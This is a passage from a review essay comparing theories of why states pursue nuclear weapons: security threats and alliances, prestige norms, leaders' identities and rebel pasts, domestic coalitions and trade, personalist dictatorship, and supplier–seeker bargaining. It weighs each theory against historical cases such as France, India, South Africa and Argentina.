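Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, writing for LSE (2014), asked instead whether commitments deter attacks. They found that having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best ways to avoid an attack, but that hosting its nuclear weapons made a negligible difference. If they and Reiter are both right, nuclear weapons stationed abroad reassure the host more than they deter its enemies.

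These correlations are hard to interpret because nuclear powers do not give guarantees at random. If the United States gives its firmest commitments to the allies most likely to build a bomb, guarantees will look less effective than they are. The protector can also threaten to withdraw its guarantee, so an ally may abstain either because it feels safe or because it fears losing its protection. Guarantees probably reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the studies disagree about which kind of commitment does so.

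### The hard cases

Debs and Monteiro offer an explanation for why most of the other threatened states did not build the bomb. Iraq wanted the bomb, but preventive strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion stopped it. West Germany gave way to pressure from the United States, which feared that a German bomb would drag it into a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden had some of the world's most advanced nuclear technology in the 1950s, but lost interest when tensions in Europe eased and it realised that the United States would help it against a Soviet attack.

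States that started programmes under little or no threat are harder for this view to explain. Monteiro and Debs can identify no adversary for Argentina, Brazil or Romania. Brazil had mastered the technology for making weapons-grade material by the 1980s but never built a weapon. Its navy minister at the time, Maximiano da Fonseca, said: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." That supports the claim that states do not acquire the bomb without a serious threat. But the appendix lists Brazil's nuclear development as lasting from 1953 to 1990, and Monteiro and Debs attribute it mainly to a desire for national autonomy, which has little to do with security. Romania's scientists secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, though nobody has established which adversary a Romanian bomb would have deterred.

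In other cases the threat came after the programme had started. The appendix dates South Africa's nuclear development from 1969 but names Angola as the threat, and Angola was a Portuguese colony until 1975. Libya began in 1970, hoping for a larger role in the Arab confrontation with Israel. The appendix lists only the United States as Libya's adversary, but the United States became a serious danger later, partly because of Libyan attacks on Americans.

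Realists reply that the theory explains why states acquire nuclear weapons, not why they start programmes. Prestige or a leader's ambition may start a programme, but Debs and Monteiro point out that every state that finished a weapon believed it faced a grave threat. They add that leaders' fears and the interests of ruling elites depend partly on a country's enemies and allies, so explanations based on them are not really rivals to the realist one. This is a good defence of the claim that threats are necessary for acquisition, but other theories are still needed to explain why Brazil and Romania started programmes.

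Debs and Monteiro also argue that the threat of attack often stops states from pursuing nuclear weapons even when no one voices it. Libya offers some support for this. A review of the programme in Tripoli in 1990 and 1991 concluded that an American attack had become more likely without the Soviet Union to restrain Washington, and Libya then tried several times to trade its programme for normal relations with the West. When those attempts failed, it stepped up its nuclear work, and it reached a deal only in 2003. In most cases, though, it is hard to tell a government that gave up for fear of an attack from one that lost interest.

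The same logic can lead a powerful state to attack a country that is not building a bomb. Debs and Monteiro warn that a government that expects to lose little in a preventive war may start one even if it doubts that the target has a weapons programme. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme.

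## The view that prestige and leaders' identities decide

Brazil and Romania worked on nuclear weapons technology although neither faced an enemy that would explain it. Two related theories explain the pursuit of nuclear weapons by what the weapon means to the people who want it. In the first, governments want the bomb as a sign of their country's rank. In the second, most leaders do not want it, and the few exceptions want it because of how they see their own nation.

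### Prestige and the French bomb

Sagan calls the first theory the "norms model". Norms are shared beliefs about what it is legitimate and proper for a state to do. He borrows from sociologists who study why institutions around the world look so alike. Malawi and Nepal, for instance, set up national airlines because their leaders believed that a modern state has one, not because the airlines made economic sense. A government might likewise want nuclear weapons because great powers have them.

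Sagan's main example is France. In the security model, France built the bomb because it doubted American protection, and was finally convinced by the Suez crisis of 1956, when Soviet threats and American economic pressure forced French troops out of Egypt. But Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France had approved secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry had found money for a prototype in May 1955. Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and had to leave Egypt too, so it is unclear why French leaders would have thought a bomb could have prevented their withdrawal. Sagan also lists seven other European states, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, that could have built the weapon and had similar reasons to fear the Soviet Union and doubt the United States, but did not build it.

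He thinks French leaders wanted to restore their country's standing. France had ended the Second World War on the winning side but much weaker than before, and it was losing its empire. The stated aim of its 1951 five-year plan was that France should "still be an important country" in ten years' time. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, seemed fairly relaxed about the Soviet threat. He was confident during the crises over Berlin in 1958 and Cuba in 1962 that Moscow would not attack Western Europe, although France had no working nuclear force in either crisis. When a strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

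This is good evidence about de Gaulle but weaker evidence about the decision to start the programme. He returned to power more than three years after Mendès France approved the research, so his views, like the Suez crisis, came too late to explain that decision. The comparison with France's neighbours is also disputable, since Debs and Monteiro offer security explanations for the restraint of West Germany and Sweden.

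Some of the evidence fits both prestige and realist explanations. French governments under de Gaulle insisted that their nuclear weapons be able to point in all directions. Sagan interprets this as a claim to worldwide importance. Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls the same policy "textbook realism", because realists expect that today's friends may become enemies.

### From great-power status to defiance

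In the 1960s, a country joined the "nuclear club" by testing a nuclear weapon. Sagan argues that the NPT changed what the bomb symbolized. By the 1990s, governments gained standing by belonging to the treaty, and the countries best known for wanting the bomb were outcasts such as Iraq and North Korea.

Sagan's example is Ukraine, which had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil when it became independent in 1991. Public support for keeping them grew from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993, but in November 1994 parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Sagan thinks the treaty made it easier to give up the weapons in several ways. Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it would be non-nuclear, mainly to assert its independence from Moscow, and politicians who later wanted to keep the weapons had to justify breaking that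 commitment. Because of the treaty, keeping them would have put Ukraine in the company of Iraq and North Korea rather than France and China. The treaty also made Western threats of joint sanctions more credible, and it allowed Ukrainians to see American money as help in keeping a promise rather than payment for their weapons.

Sagan accepts that economic pressure was critical, so the case mostly supports the modest claim that norms make pressure work better. He also thinks the norm against new nuclear states could not have developed without the support of the most powerful states, which expected it to serve their interests. It later constrained them too. In January 1995 the United States dropped its demand that a planned nuclear test ban let states leave easily after ten years. Non-nuclear states regarded the demand as illegitimate, and Washington wanted them to agree to extend the NPT permanently.

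Maria Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) looks more closely at why states go along with the norm. Some governments become persuaded that they are better off without nuclear weapons. Others still see the attraction but conform to avoid the social penalties for breaking the rule, or follow the example of a country they admire. Persuaded and conforming governments behave much alike as long as the treaty is strong. If it weakens, a persuaded government should keep its restraint, while one that merely conforms may reconsider.

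If norms matter, nuclear-armed states can increase demand for nuclear weapons by how they talk about their own. Under the security model, the United States should reassure its allies. An American threat to use nuclear weapons first may do that, but other governments also learn from it that great powers rely on such threats. Sagan suggested giving countries another route to prestige, such as permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stayed non-nuclear.

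India and Pakistan both had elected leaders when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which counts against the idea that the bomb now appeals mainly to outcasts. Sagan agrees that security, not prestige, best explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan.

### Fear and pride

Norms shared by a whole society cannot easily explain why one leader wants the bomb and the next does not. Hymans (2006) therefore looks at individual leaders in *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*. He thinks the effects of getting a bomb are so hard to foresee that no leader can decide to get one by weighing the pros and cons, so the puzzle for him is why any state has nuclear weapons at all.

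His answer is the leader's "national identity conception", a stable belief about what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks. Leaders form it by comparing their nation with an outsider, which may be one country or a group such as the Communist bloc. They differ in whether they see the outsider as a rival within some wider community ("sportsmanlike") or as an enemy with opposite values ("oppositional"). They also differ in whether they believe their nation is at least the outsider's equal ("nationalist") or naturally below it ("subaltern").

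| | Sportsmanlike | Oppositional |
|---|---|---|
| **Nationalist** | Pride without fear: develops nuclear technology and may resist the NPT, but does not want the bomb | Fear and pride: wants the bomb |
| **Subaltern** | Neither: accepts the NPT and has little interest in a nuclear umbrella | Fear without pride: wants a superpower's protection |

An oppositional leader fears the outsider, and this fear makes the danger look larger and the leader more impatient to act. The leader also wants to feel less afraid, and a powerful weapon can satisfy that desire whether or not it makes the country safer. Pride makes a nationalist leader overestimate what the nation can achieve, play down the risk of accidents and prefer to act alone. Fear combined with pride leads to a bomb, whereas a leader who feels only fear looks for a protector.

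Hymans argues that the arrival of an oppositional nationalist leader is practically enough to produce a decision to build the bomb, provided that the country has some nuclear experience, it is in fairly intense contact with the feared outsider, and the leader controls the government. The theory covers the decision to build the bomb, not whether the effort succeeds, which Hymans addressed in later work on badly managed programmes.

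He tested it on France, India, Australia and Argentina. By his estimates, all four could have built a weapon by 1961. All faced a stronger power and had an influential nuclear bureaucracy, and all but Australia aspired to regional or great-power status. None of these factors explains why only France and India built the bomb. The result counts against supply-side explanations and also against a simple prestige theory, because Argentina wanted status but did not build a bomb.

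Argentina stayed outside the NPT until 1995 and built up its nuclear industry, which made many foreigners suspect a weapons programme. But Hymans reports that the military junta of the 1970s considered the bomb a "strategic absurdity". This fits his category of proud but unafraid leaders. Hymans counts Brazil and Britain as threats to Argentina, while Monteiro and Debs find no adversary serious enough to justify a bomb. If they are right, the security model explains Argentina's restraint equally well.

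Hymans dates India's decision to acquire nuclear weapons to 1998, forty years after he thinks the country became capable of building one. He says that most Indian leaders in the 1990s still held the idea of India left by the first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The decision came when Atal Bihari Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party took power. France decided in 1954, under Mendès France, several years after it had acquired the necessary skills. Technical momentum does not easily explain either delay.

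### Measuring identity from speeches

Hymans scored leaders on both dimensions by analysing how they described the outside world in their major public speeches. He did this to avoid the criticism that he calls leaders oppositional nationalists only after learning that they wanted the bomb.

Hymans gives the results for six Australian prime ministers between 1945 and 1975. Two, John Gorton and William McMahon, scored high on both opposition and national pride. Gorton, who governed from 1968 to 1971, was the only one of the six who tried to get the bomb. McMahon, who succeeded him, had tried to stop the effort.

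So the scores were right about Gorton but wrong about McMahon. Hymans replies that the score is only one indicator, and that a fuller reading of McMahon's views shows he did not share Gorton's outlook. That may be true, but Hymans made this judgement already knowing what McMahon had done, and the scores were supposed to avoid that kind of hindsight. Hymans also had discretion over which outsiders to use. He scored Gorton and McMahon on how they spoke about Communists, but an earlier prime minister on the great powers and a later one on Asian states.

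Still, the Australian comparison is useful because it involves two leaders of the same country. In 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia, and in 1969 the United States told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence. Those events could explain Gorton's interest in the bomb, but McMahon faced much the same situation and did not want it, so the leader seems to have made a difference.

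Hymans's own table lists Australia as never having decided to build the bomb, even though Gorton wanted it. A study of state behaviour would therefore miss a leader's desire for the bomb, which is what Hymans's theory explains. *The Study of Leaders in Nuclear Proliferation and How to Reinvigorate It* recommends that researchers try to explain leaders' attitudes instead.

### Leaders who were once rebels

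A leader's life before taking office is easier to measure than identity, and a later nuclear decision cannot have influenced it. In *When Leaders Matter* (2013 manuscript; article published 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz asked whether leaders who were once rebels are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected so because people who have fought for control of a state should value its independence and distrust foreign protectors, and people who have survived a rebellion should be more willing to take risks.

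Their data cover 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000, with one observation for each year a leader was in office. A rebel is anyone who had taken part in a violent or peaceful effort to overthrow a government, including a colonial or occupying one. This broad definition includes Mao, de Gaulle and Nehru, and covers about 36 per cent of observations. Of the 41 leaders in 16 countries who pursued the bomb, 29 are coded as former rebels. In the 1980s, leaders with a rebel past were pursuing the bomb in 8.4 per cent of observations, and other leaders in 2.2 per cent.

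The main statistical model controls for wealth, alliances, trade, NPT membership and several other factors. In it, an otherwise typical leader has a nearly 25 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb each year with a rebel past and about a 4 per cent chance without one, which makes former rebels 6.4 times as likely to pursue it. These probabilities are high partly because they describe the start of a leader's time in office, when new programmes are most likely. In *Rebel With A Bomb*, their 2015 summary of the article, Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that former rebels are "five times more likely". In *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, Park also found from a study of 1,400 leaders that personality and experience influence nuclear decisions.

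One objection is that dangerous circumstances may produce both rebel leaders and nuclear programmes. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 29 rebels who pursued the bomb. Germany had occupied both countries, so many politicians of that generation had been in the resistance. Their rebel past may reflect their country's history more than their personalities.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's result holds when they exclude France and Yugoslavia, when they count only leaders who came to power by regular means, and when they control for recent civil war. It also holds when they match former rebels with other leaders in similar countries. They also compared leaders of the same country with one another, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between countries. This comparison cannot rule out that a country turns to a former rebel just when it becomes more threatened. The study makes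 it much less likely that the pattern is a coincidence of national history, but it does not prove that rebellion itself changes how leaders think about the bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether independence or appetite for risk matters more.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that a rebel past may be one source of oppositional nationalism, which would support Hymans. India makes the connection doubtful, because Nehru was a rebel by their definition but did not choose the bomb. They also say that India began pursuing the weapon in 1964 under Lal Bahadur Shastri, whereas Hymans dates the decision to 1998, though he admits that this date is open to question. If the earlier date is right, India's programme began decades before the change of outlook that Hymans uses to explain it.

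### Can leaders' identities help with forecasting?

According to Hymans, only about a fifth of the states able to build nuclear weapons have done so. In November 2006 he advised forecasters not to panic, because few people want the bomb badly enough. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since, which supports his view, but any theory that most governments have little demand for them would have predicted the same.

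Predicting which country will be next is much harder. Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that officials should be especially worried when a former rebel takes power. They estimate, for example, that Ukraine had a 9 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in 1994 and would have had a 38 per cent chance under a former rebel. But former rebels are far more common than nuclear programmes. Even in the 1980s, more than nine in ten observations of former rebels in office involved no pursuit of the bomb, so a warning based only on a rebel past would nearly always be a false alarm.

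Leader-based theories are probably most useful for forecasting the next few years in countries that already have the necessary technology. Threats and industrial capacity often change slowly, whereas a new leader can change policy quickly. Iran's change of Supreme Leader may be an opportunity to test this. The theories are much less useful for forecasting what particular countries will do over decades, because nobody knows who will be governing them.

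## The view that domestic coalitions decide

On the domestic-politics view, a state seeks nuclear weapons when the groups that gain from them control the decision. A leader who wants a bomb needs scientists to design it, officials to fund it and usually soldiers to take charge of it. Some of these people may want it before the leader does. A weapons programme brings them money, jobs, prestige or votes whether or not it makes the country safer, while other groups in the country lose from it.

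### Who gains from a bomb

Sagan names three groups that often appear in the histories of nuclear programmes. The first is the nuclear establishment, meaning state laboratories and the agencies that run civilian reactors. Parts of the military may join it, usually the air force but sometimes a navy that wants reactors for its ships. The third group is politicians, who have a reason to help if their party or the public favours a bomb.

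His "domestic politics model" draws on research on how the American and Soviet governments chose weapons during the Cold War. Scientists propose a weapon because the work is exciting and keeps their laboratory funded. They find officers whose service would operate it, and together they win over ministers and legislators by exaggerating foreign threats and playing down the cost. In this model, a threat gives the bomb's supporters an opportunity but is not the main reason for the programme.

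Realists accept that such interests exist but think they determine only details, such as whether a country builds 500 missiles or 1,000. Sagan admits a bigger problem: nobody has a good theory of when these coalitions form and when they win. Dozens of countries have nuclear scientists who would like larger budgets, but few of those countries have ever had a weapons programme.

### India's 1974 test

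India is Sagan's best case. He disputes the security explanation, which holds that India had to respond to China's 1964 test and needed ten years of research to do so. On that account, India then stockpiled material and components without deploying weapons, a clever way to deter China without alarming its other neighbours.

Sagan describes a long fight among Indian officials over nuclear weapons. After China's nuclear test, Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could build a bomb in 18 months and 50 of them for under $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because he had estimates of $42 million to $84 million. He compromised by allowing a secret project that would let India set off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion within six months of a political decision. Bhabha's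 successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the work. When Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a test allied with the defence laboratories and lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who approved it.

Gandhi consulted only a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before, and nobody asked the armed forces how they would use the weapon. India had no systematic plan for further tests and was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance. Gandhi faced urgent problems at home, including a recession, riots, a divided party and a railway strike. In June 1974 pollsters found that 91 per cent of literate adults knew of the test and that 90 per cent of those were proud of it. Her support rose by a third in a month.

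None of this proves Gandhi's motive. A government hiding a test from its foreign suppliers would also tell very few people. The polling institute attributed her recovery partly to her handling of the strike. She later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she conceded that the test "would have been useful for elections." Even scientists who had pushed for the test acknowledged that they could not know her reasons.

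The delay is harder to explain by security needs, because a government that urgently needed a deterrent would be unlikely to let the head of its atomic agency stop the work. China's bomb probably explains why India had an explosives project, while domestic politics probably explains why the project stalled and when it finished.

### Programmes that ended

If domestic interests sustain a programme, a change of government may end it even when the country's enemies stay the same. Sagan applies this argument to South Africa, whose official reason for building the bomb was the threat from Angola. Cuban troops arrived in Angola only in 1975, but the minister of mines had authorised the first research in 1971, and the prime minister had approved the construction of devices in 1974. The nuclear and mining industries had promoted the project, hoping to use nuclear explosions in mining. The designers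 did not consult the military, and their first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver.

F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's nuclear weapons as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government burned the programme's records before announcing that the programme had existed. Sagan infers that de Klerk did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to govern next. This is plausible, but the country's security was already improving when he took office, following a 1988 agreement on independence for neighbouring Namibia. The evidence that domestic interests started the programme is stronger than the evidence that they ended it.

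For Argentina and Brazil, Sagan relies on work by the political scientist Etel Solingen. New civilian governments in both countries abandoned their nuclear programmes, even though Argentina's defeat by nuclear-armed Britain in the 1982 Falklands war should have made a bomb more attractive. The governments' supporters included banks, exporters and monetary agencies, which wanted access to foreign markets and saw the programmes as a waste of money. But if Hymans is right that the Argentine junta never wanted a bomb, the new coalition in Argentina gave up an expensive nuclear industry rather than a weapon.

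### Coalitions that live by trade

Solingen developed this explanation into a general theory, first in a 1994 article and then in a book. She classifies ruling coalitions by how they stay in power. An outward-looking coalition promises growth through exports and foreign investment, so it needs open markets, willing lenders and calm neighbours. A weapons programme puts all of these at risk, and the coalition's own supporters would bear the losses.

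An inward-looking coalition depends on protected industries, state enterprises and often the military. These groups do little business abroad, so isolation hurts them less and may protect them from competitors. In lecture slides, Solingen calls nuclear programmes "allies" of such coalitions because they support a large technical bureaucracy, spend money outside normal budget control and feed nationalist myths. The myths can come from "actual or imaginary output", so a programme may be useful to its sponsors even if it never produces a weapon. This could help explain why Libya kept its programme going for more than thirty years.

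Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) tests the theory on nine countries in two regions. In East Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have grown rich by exporting and have no nuclear weapons, while North Korea has a closed economy and nuclear weapons. She finds the reverse pattern in the Middle East, where Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya have all been suspected of seeking nuclear weapons and Egypt is the exception in recent decades. The Wilson Center's account of the book's launch says that she turned to domestic politics because of "empirical problems" in realism. One such problem is that China and North Korea both tested nuclear weapons and their neighbours did not follow. East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017) adds that this restraint survived a decade of North Korean advances, even under nationalist leaders such as Japan's Shinzo Abe.

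The same article mentions Abe's eagerness to reaffirm the American alliance, which points to the main difficulty with Solingen's comparison. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had American protection as well as access to the American market, and the protection probably made it easier for exporters and investors to become powerful. If so, that protection could have caused both their economic orientation and their nuclear restraint. Egypt raises the same problem. One dataset dates the end of its weapons programme to 1974, the year President Anwar Sadat began opening the economy to foreign investors, which fits Solingen's theory well. But in the same decade Egypt also switched from Soviet to American patronage and made peace with Israel.

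Taiwan and South Korea pose a different problem for Solingen's theory. In the same dataset, Taiwan pursued a weapon from 1967 to 1977 and South Korea from 1970 to 1978, when both were already growing through exports. Their coalitions evidently did not keep them from starting. Dependence on trade may still have made it easier for the United States to stop them, in which case Solingen's theory and the alliance explanation partly describe the same pressure.

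### Does trade predict restraint?

Kroenig found no sign in his models, described earlier, that openness to trade lowers a state's chance of acquiring the bomb. But he measured actual trade, while Solingen's theory is about what a ruling coalition wants, and the two can differ a great deal. A country that depends on oil exports trades heavily even if its rulers detest foreign investors, and a very large economy may trade little relative to its size even if free traders run it. Kroenig's main models also concern acquisition rather than the decision to start a programme.

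So his result does little damage to the theory. But if trade figures cannot show a coalition's orientation, scholars have to judge it from speeches, policies and alliances among interest groups, usually when they already know whether the country sought a bomb. This risks the same hindsight that Sagan criticises in realists.

Some states with open economies have armed anyway. Britain and France did so before the NPT existed, when building a bomb put little trade at risk. India is harder to explain, because it tested in 1998 after seven years of economic liberalisation. Israel has kept its weapons while becoming a trading economy with heavy foreign investment. These last two cases suggest that the economic penalty for having a bomb depends on which states the United States and other large economies choose to punish, so an outward-looking coalition that expects to be forgiven has much less reason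 to abstain.

### Dictators without a coalition to stop them

Most statistical studies have found that democracies and dictatorships are about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) argues that these studies missed an effect of regime type by treating all dictatorships alike. In a personalist dictatorship, one person controls appointments, the security forces and any ruling party. Other dictators answer to a party or a group of generals who can remove them.

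Way and Weeks think personalist dictators have an unusually strong motive to seek nuclear weapons, because they fear that foreigners will overthrow them. These rulers cannot easily protect themselves with a good army, since competent generals might stage a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even among his senior officers. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are less dangerous to the ruler. Such dictators also have few colleagues who can veto the expense, and they can blame foreign enemies for the country's isolation.

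To test this, the 2012 draft of *Making it Personal* uses data on each country in each year from 1946 to 2009. For years up to 1999, Way and Weeks score regimes on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but their successors Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. Their main models leave out alliances and past conflicts, which most earlier studies include. Personalist dictators start more conflicts, so holding conflict constant would remove part of the effect Way and Weeks want to measure. Instead, they measure danger by the number of neighbours a country has, because a dictator cannot choose it.

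They ran every model with two sets of programme dates, one by Jo and Gartzke and the other by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist regimes' years spent pursuing the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of other regimes' years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds ratio for pursuing in a given year (four main models) | 5 to 11 | 6 to 26 |
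| Hazard ratio for starting a programme | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

The odds ratios exaggerate how much more likely these dictators are to decide to seek a bomb, because a long, failing programme counts again every year. The hazard ratios, which count only the start of a programme, suggest that personalist regimes are roughly two and a half to three times as likely to begin one. Those estimates rest on only 15 or 17 programmes, and some are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

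Still, the pattern is fairly robust. The odds result holds when Way and Weeks drop North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, and when they replace neighbours with measures of rivalry. Other dictatorships do not differ significantly from democracies. A more basic limitation is that the data treat each country as a single decision-maker. Both sets of dates list India as pursuing a weapon continuously from 1964 to 1987, including the years when Sarabhai had stopped the work.

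Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, argues in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to acquire them. Way and Weeks expect much the same, because the practices that weaken a dictator's army should also weaken his laboratories.

The number of states seeking nuclear weapons fell even as personalist regimes became more common. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), these regimes grew from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010. By Singh and Way's dates, six states were pursuing the bomb in 1988 and only Iran was in 2009, and Way and Weeks do not count Iran as personalist. Personalist rule may make a particular country more likely to seek the bomb, but some other factor has been reducing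 that risk almost everywhere.

### Strengthening the bomb's opponents

If domestic coalitions decide whether a state seeks a bomb, outsiders should reward the groups that oppose one and penalise those that want one. Sagan suggests that lenders such as the International Monetary Fund could deduct the estimated cost of a suspect programme from their loans, giving others who compete for the budget a reason to fight it. Foreign governments could also give a programme's critics better information about its costs and accident risks. They could offer scientists civilian research, and officers other prestigious work such as peacekeeping. He warns against expecting too much, since foreigners cannot control most of what drives these decisions.

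In this model, the NPT helps prevent proliferation by creating officials and diplomats whose careers depend on the treaty. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm also matters, because politicians elsewhere who want a bomb can cite those powers' continued reliance on their own weapons.

In Solingen's theory, trade and investment make good rewards because they enlarge the groups that would lose from isolation. Broad sanctions are riskier because they can ruin the exporters who oppose a programme and leave protected industries in charge, a problem that became important in Iran.

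Outsiders have few domestic opponents to strengthen under a personalist dictator. Way and Weeks cite research finding that sanctions destabilise such dictators more than other autocrats, perhaps because personalists need foreign income to pay their supporters. But a ruler who wants the bomb as insurance against overthrow may respond by working harder to get it. For the same reason, Way and Weeks warn that removing one dictator by force may make others more determined to build the weapon.

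## The view that suppliers and seekers bargain

A supplier that suspects a buyer of wanting a bomb may refuse to sell it a plant that it would sell to another country. The buyer knows this, so it may hide its purpose, hurry to finish before anyone objects, or give up because it expects to be stopped. Monteiro and Debs include an adversary's possible attack in their theory, and Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions keeps some states from starting a weapons program. If governments act on what they expect of one another, supply and demand are hard to measure separately. For example, a state may show no interest in an enrichment plant because nobody would sell it one.

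### How seekers respond to pressure

Bas and Coe model a state that is developing a weapon and an opponent that can see its progress only imperfectly. If the two do not reach a deal, the opponent watches the programme and attacks only when the bomb seems close. The outcome then depends partly on luck, so in the model two states with the same ability and desire for a bomb can end up with different results. The state may make a breakthrough that nobody notices and finish a weapon, or the opponent may misread the signs and start a war over a programme that was years from success.

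Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) argues that the pressure a state expects also affects how it pursues a weapon. He distinguishes four strategies.

| Strategy | What the state does | Which states choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Develops the technology but puts off deciding on a weapon | States with no acute threat, with a nuclear-armed protector, or without agreement at home on a bomb |
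| Sprinting | Builds a weapon as fast as it can | Threatened, unprotected states that agree on a bomb and are hard to attack or coerce |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds a weapon while a great power shields it from punishment | Similar states that are vulnerable but useful to a great power |
| Hiding | Builds a weapon in secret | Similar states that are vulnerable and have no such shelter |

China sprinted for the bomb, Pakistan pursued it under American shelter in the 1980s, and Iraq hid its program. The idea of shelter helps explain why Washington made so little use of its leverage over Pakistan. Debs and Monteiro's theory does not explain this. A great power that needs a client's help cannot easily threaten to abandon it, and the client has reason to finish the bomb while its help is still needed.

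Hiding usually fails, and in Narang's account South Africa is the only hider that finished a weapon. But a government caught hiding a programme may still agree to stop. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that it is more likely to comply if it can deny that it cheated, because it then avoids the political damage of visibly backing down. Civilian uses of the technology make this denial possible. If he is right, demanding a confession may make a settlement harder to reach.

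### Collusion between the superpowers

Pressure on a seeker works poorly if one great power applies it while another offers help. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem. They use a game-theoretic model to combine two scholarly views of the NPT, one that sees it as a grand bargain most states accepted willingly and another that sees it as a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

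In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and abstain voluntarily, as long as they expect others to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless, and if they get it, their neighbours may reconsider. The superpowers therefore coerce these few states. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Elisabeth Roehrlich explains that Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

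Collusion holds only if both superpowers think a nuclear-armed client does them more harm than good. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. They changed their minds after France and China became less obedient allies. Each superpower also has to trust the other not to exploit its restraint. If Washington punishes an ally for seeking a bomb and Moscow then befriends that ally, Washington may lose the ally without stopping the weapon.

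The third condition is that few states need coercing. Enforcement takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly. Civilian technology and other benefits may not dissuade a determined government, but they reduce the number of governments that the superpowers have to confront. Low demand thus makes it easier to restrict supply, and successful restriction reassures states that their neighbours will not arm.

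Coe and Vaynman find support for these predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join the NPT or did not comply with it. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies found little effect.

Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts that unruly allies were the main reason. He thinks that once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, which required keeping the bomb from West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said that Indian or Pakistani weapons would not cause serious international tension, whereas West German ones would raise the danger of a third world war. Moscow refrained from criticising India's 1974 test. This suggests that the superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons much more firmly where their own security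 was at stake, and colluded elsewhere only when they had to give up little.

### American strategies of inhibition

Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) focuses more on the United States alone. He argues that since 1945 it has tried to keep both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons, and that this aim was as important as containing communism and opening markets. Its methods included treaties, coercion and security guarantees, which targeted both supply and demand. Gavin thinks that without this effort the world might have many more nuclear-armed states. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, agree that American policy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but argue that it is becoming less effective.

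Washington's effort to limit proliferation did not always end when a state acquired nuclear weapons. Political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that after failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, the United States pressed them not to test or declare their weapons. A secret arsenal was less likely to provoke neighbours into building their own.

But Julia Macdonald asks what would fall outside "inhibition" if it includes civilian nuclear aid and stationing nuclear weapons on allies' territory. In the late 1950s the United States began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, partly so that they would not build their own. Nuti points out that sharing also increased some allies' interest in the bomb, and that American control over the weapons had become dangerously weak by 1960. Washington also sometimes put other aims first. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan,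 Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being." Gavin has good evidence that the United States usually opposed new nuclear powers, but less evidence that this opposition determined its policy when it conflicted with other aims.

### How great-power rivalry opens the nuclear market

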